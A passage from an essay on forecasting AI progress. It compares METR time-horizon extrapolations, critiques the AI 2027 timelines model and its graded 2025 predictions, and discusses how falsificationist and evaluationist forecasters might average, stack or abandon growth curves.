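- Growth continues unchanged, and the horizon reaches a working month after 406 days.
- AI systems speed up AI research enough to halve the doubling time, and it takes 293 days.
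- A shortage of chips or electricity doubles the doubling time, and it takes 632 days.
- Developers pause training for six months and then resume at the old rate, and it takes about 590 days.

No score calculated in September could distinguish between these futures. Researchers had the same difficulty comparing Moore's law with Wright's. A curve that ties time horizons to the calendar resembles Moore's law, while one that ties them to computing power resembles Wright's. Only the second can be used to forecast the effect of a chip shortage.

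Some evidence suggests that AI has already sped up AI research. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

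This evidence is weaker than it might appear. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the improvement. It added that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

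The finding also seems to conflict with Epoch's index, which shows the best public AI models improving at a steady rate since 2024. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi suggests that unreleased models explain the difference. One can argue from public models alone that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace, but that argument fails when the unreleased models that METR saw are included. If so, a forecaster who relies on public results may learn of a change in pace several months late.

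A pause in development would create the opposite problem, since a forecast could miss its date even if its curve described the technology correctly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, specified in August 2026 that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This condition is reasonable because outsiders can often check whether a government or a company has slowed development, but it also means that a missed date after a slowdown would not refute the forecast.

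Horizons on test tasks may also stop tracking the work people care about. In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), after it had stopped updating its earlier chart. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but AI models do worse on tasks that require judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

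Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening. He reports that between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. His evidence covers only four months at one company, but if he is right, an AI model could reach a time horizon of one working month on METR's tasks long before anyone could rely on it to do a month of ordinary research.

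### The AI 2027 timelines model

The AI Futures Project has gone further than most in turning METR's record into a dated forecast. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems automate coding and become superintelligent in the course of 2027. A statistical model accompanied it. The model forecasts when a company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions works as follows:

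- Start with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes.
- Assume that the first doubling takes about 4.5 months. In some simulations later doublings take equally long, and in a similar number each takes 10% less time than the last.
- Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, chose ten years, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half.
- Add a few months for the system to become cheap and fast, then shorten the total because AI will speed up research on the way.
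- Repeat with many different parameter values to get a range of dates.

titotal objected most strongly to the shrinking doubling times. The curve becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months whatever the starting horizon, so it would do so on the same date if AI models could manage only tasks of 15 nanoseconds. The forecasters had also treated the 10% as certain, although it has a large effect on the result.

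In its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because on this curve doublings were slower when horizons were shorter. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings, so the first would need to take roughly 16 years. This removes the absurdity, but the forecast is still sensitive to its parameters. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10% less, the curve becomes infinite after 90 months instead of 45.

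The AI Futures Project defended faster-than-exponential growth mainly on conceptual grounds:

- Developers will eventually build a system that is better than humans at coding tasks of every length.
- METR measures a task's length by the time people need for it, so that system's time horizon will be infinite.
- An exponential curve is finite at every date.
- So growth must at some point become faster than exponential.

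The second premise is disputable, because METR's horizon depends on an AI model's success rate. A system could beat people on tasks of every length and still have a finite horizon because it fails more often as tasks get longer. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show when growth will depart from the exponential. Lifland's intuition was that doublings become only slightly easier between hours and weeks, and much easier between weeks and years. He acknowledged that the curve did not match this intuition, but he had found no better curve that was equally simple.

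titotal also found errors that did not depend on anyone's intuition. One was a bug in how the model calculated the speed-up from AI research, and correcting it moved the median date by about nine months. After the AI Futures Project had dealt with this and other problems, including some that another critic had found, the median under Lifland's parameters moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. None of this required a new observation of AI.

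The two sides also disagree about whether anyone should act on such a model. titotal thinks people should base decisions on a model only if it has strong conceptual support or fits existing data well, and that this one did neither. Lifland replies that people can't avoid decisions that depend on the future of AI. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, which pays off over decades, assumes something about AI even if they ignore it. He is right, but the student needs only a rough probability that AI will transform legal work before the degree pays off, and a detailed simulation may make that probability look better founded than it is.

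The group has kept revising its forecasts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system that a leading AI company would value more than all its human software engineers. The change came partly from adopting METR's expanded set of tasks.

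In August the AI Futures Project added two other ways to forecast when the automated coder will arrive, one based on company revenue and one on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version of the uplift method, the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log<sub>2</sub>19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

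That result depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody has measured well. Answers in an internal survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4, while Kokotajlo thought a METR study supported a lower bound of about 1.04. With the other two numbers unchanged, the result is 13 months for an uplift of 4 and 44 months for an uplift of 1.04.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement would be more impressive if different people had chosen the parameters without knowing each other's answers. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift method before setting his parameters for the full one.

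### Grading a forecast that missed

The AI Futures Project also checked AI 2027's predictions about 2025, and concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that quantitative progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. A falsificationist could have rejected the scenario at the first clear miss. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was predicted.

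The other results were mixed. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The predictions about computing power were mostly on schedule. AI's contribution to software research was well behind the prediction, mainly because the forecasters had overestimated it at the start.

The grade for time horizons depends on what counts as the forecast. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical simulation in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve that the AI Futures Project had published. titotal had already pointed out that this curve didn't come from the model. A group that wants to learn from its record has to save the exact forecast as well as the graph.

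The overall grade also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Averaging the 15 predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. But seven of them concern computing power, so the AI Futures Project preferred to average within categories first, which gives 58% to 66%. By August 2026 it put the pace at 70% to 90%, but judged that the scenario had been wrong about China, where the government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects.

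It then used the pace to correct the dates. In the scenario, the rapid phase begins about 21 months after April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after about 32 months (21/0.65), in late 2027, and at 75% it would begin after 28 months, in mid-2027. The first grading also allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the start to mid-2028.

This is a more useful repair than excusing each miss separately, because a single number has to account for every late prediction. However, that number fits badly when one measure progresses at a fifth of the predicted pace and another is ahead of schedule. The grade can also change quickly. AI 2027 predicted that AI would speed up software research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026, and Zvi took METR's report on Anthropic to mean that reality was several months ahead of the scenario. METR's figure and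 the scenario's do not measure quite the same thing, but a measure that counted heavily against AI 2027 in the first grading may no longer do so.

### How other forecasters did

A pace of 65% shows how far AI 2027 missed, but not whether other forecasters did better. For comparison, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey in which 421 people, mostly early in their careers and expecting rapid progress, made forecasts for the end of 2025.

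| Quantity | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cyber-security) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

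Like AI 2027, the survey overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. It was much less accurate on revenue, where the actual figure was almost twice the median forecast. AI 2027's revenue prediction, for OpenAI alone, was only about 10% too low, though it had the advantage of being made a few months later.

People who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 did about as well at short-range forecasting as those who expected it later, as one would expect if short-range results barely distinguish between long-range views. Two forecasters can also agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. One may think a high score shows that AI can soon do the corresponding job, while the other thinks the job requires much more.

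Other experts have mostly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI specialists and people with strong forecasting records, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a time-horizon forecast from mid-January that looked clearly too low by early March.

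A single bad parameter can make a long-range forecast badly wrong. A comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on Ajeya Cotra's earlier model of AI timelines. Cotra forecast spending and the price of computing well, but assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year when the rate turned out to be about 200%. Over five years, algorithms would improve by a factor of 3.7 at the assumed rate and 243 at the actual rate.

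Forecasts of faster progress are not always better. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several that expected events too early, including a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2025. People also tend to remember the forecasts that proved too slow, because nobody can yet show that a prediction for 2040 is too early.

### Combining forecasts instead of choosing one

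The simplest alternative to picking a single curve is to average the forecasts, which works best when their errors have opposite signs. If one forecast is 20 too high and another is 10 too low, their average is 5 too high. If both are too low, the average is worse than the better of the two.

Averaging forecasts has generally worked well. In the M4 competition of 2018, which tested forecasting methods on 100,000 series of economic and other data, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations. Researchers have often found that equal weights do as well as carefully estimated ones, because weights estimated from a short record are unreliable. But most of this evidence concerns forecasts a few periods ahead, so it gives limited support to a combined forecast for 2032.

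When combining the models' forecasts, it is better to average the probabilities they give to each outcome than to average their curves, because the combined forecast then keeps both possibilities. Averaging the logarithms of the 207-day and 120-day curves produces another exponential, with a doubling time of 152 days, which no longer shows how far apart the originals were. It is also almost exactly the compromise curve that fitted METR's results up to 2025 and was then too low for Claude Opus 4.6.

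Stacking is a way to choose the weights for such a mixture. If model k gives outcome y<sub>i</sub> the probability p<sub>k</sub>(y<sub>i</sub>) without having used that outcome, one chooses non-negative weights w<sub>k</sub> that add up to 1 and make

Σ<sub>i</sub> ln[Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k</sub>p<sub>k</sub>(y<sub>i</sub>)]

as large as possible. In other words, stacking looks for the mixture with the best log score on data that the models had not seen.

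The coin that lands heads 70% of the time shows why this suits false models. Bayesian updating settled on the 60% model alone, but stacking can combine it with the 90% model. With weights of two thirds and one third, the mixture gives heads a probability of (2/3) × 0.6 + (1/3) × 0.9 = 0.7, which is correct even though both models are wrong. If the coin were fair, stacking would put all the weight on the 60% model and still be wrong, because no mixture of the two models gives 50%.

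Stacking helps less with AI growth curves, partly because there are few AI models to learn the weights from. The 120-day curve and the shrinking curve have also given almost the same forecasts so far, so the record gives very little basis for dividing the weight between them. If every curve assumes that growth continues, no set of weights will produce a plateau. The AI Futures Project takes a weighted mixture of its three methods, but its forecasters chose the weights by judgement, with the most on coding uplift. That is sensible with so little data, provided nobody mistakes the weights for a result of testing.

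### What each side would advise

A strict falsificationist would tell a forecaster to drop the 207-day curve, because its predictions were far too low for the AI models of early 2026, and to look for a theory of why horizons grow. Until someone has such a theory, the falsificationist would either give no date for a working month or present any date as an untested conjecture. An evaluationist would use the curves that have predicted best and report the spread between them. From the four curves above, she might say that the horizon will probably reach a working month between January 2027 and early 2028, with some chance of a later date in case growth slows. She would give a much wider range for ten working years.

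A falsificationist and an evaluationist would also disagree about when to abandon a curve. The 120-day curve gives a horizon of about 132 hours for mid-March 2027. The forecaster could announce now which tasks she will use, how she will treat cheating, and that an estimate below 66 or above 264 hours will count as a failure. If the curve failed, a falsificationist would drop it, but an evaluationist would first check its rivals. A result of 50 hours would favour the 207-day curve, which gives 54, and a result of 300 would favour the 89-day curve, which gives 275. If the result were 1,000 hours, all three would have failed, and the evaluationist would keep the 89-day curve, the closest of the three, until she found a better one.

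Both should want the forecaster to name such signs early. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* criticizes Anthropic for predicting powerful AI without making intermediate predictions. It gives the prediction about a 6% chance and describes the progress up to 2027 that would be needed for it to come true. Such a description lets people judge the forecast before the final date, when there may still be time to change plans.

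The disagreement matters less for decisions that are hard to reverse, because neither side has a good reason to base them on one curve. Suppose a government agency wants new safety tests ready before horizons reach a working month, and each month late is three times as bad as each month early. It should aim for a date with a 25% chance of being too late. An evaluationist who gave the four curves equal weight would choose a date between 10 January and 10 March 2027. If the agency planned by the 207-day curve alone and one of the others turned out to be right, it would be 9 to 13 months late.

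A falsificationist who follows David Miller would say that the curves' past success gives no support to those weights. She could instead advise the agency to start its final preparations when the measured horizon reaches half a working month. The agency would not need to know the date in advance, but it would have to finish them within one doubling of the horizon, which could take 207 days or fewer than 89.
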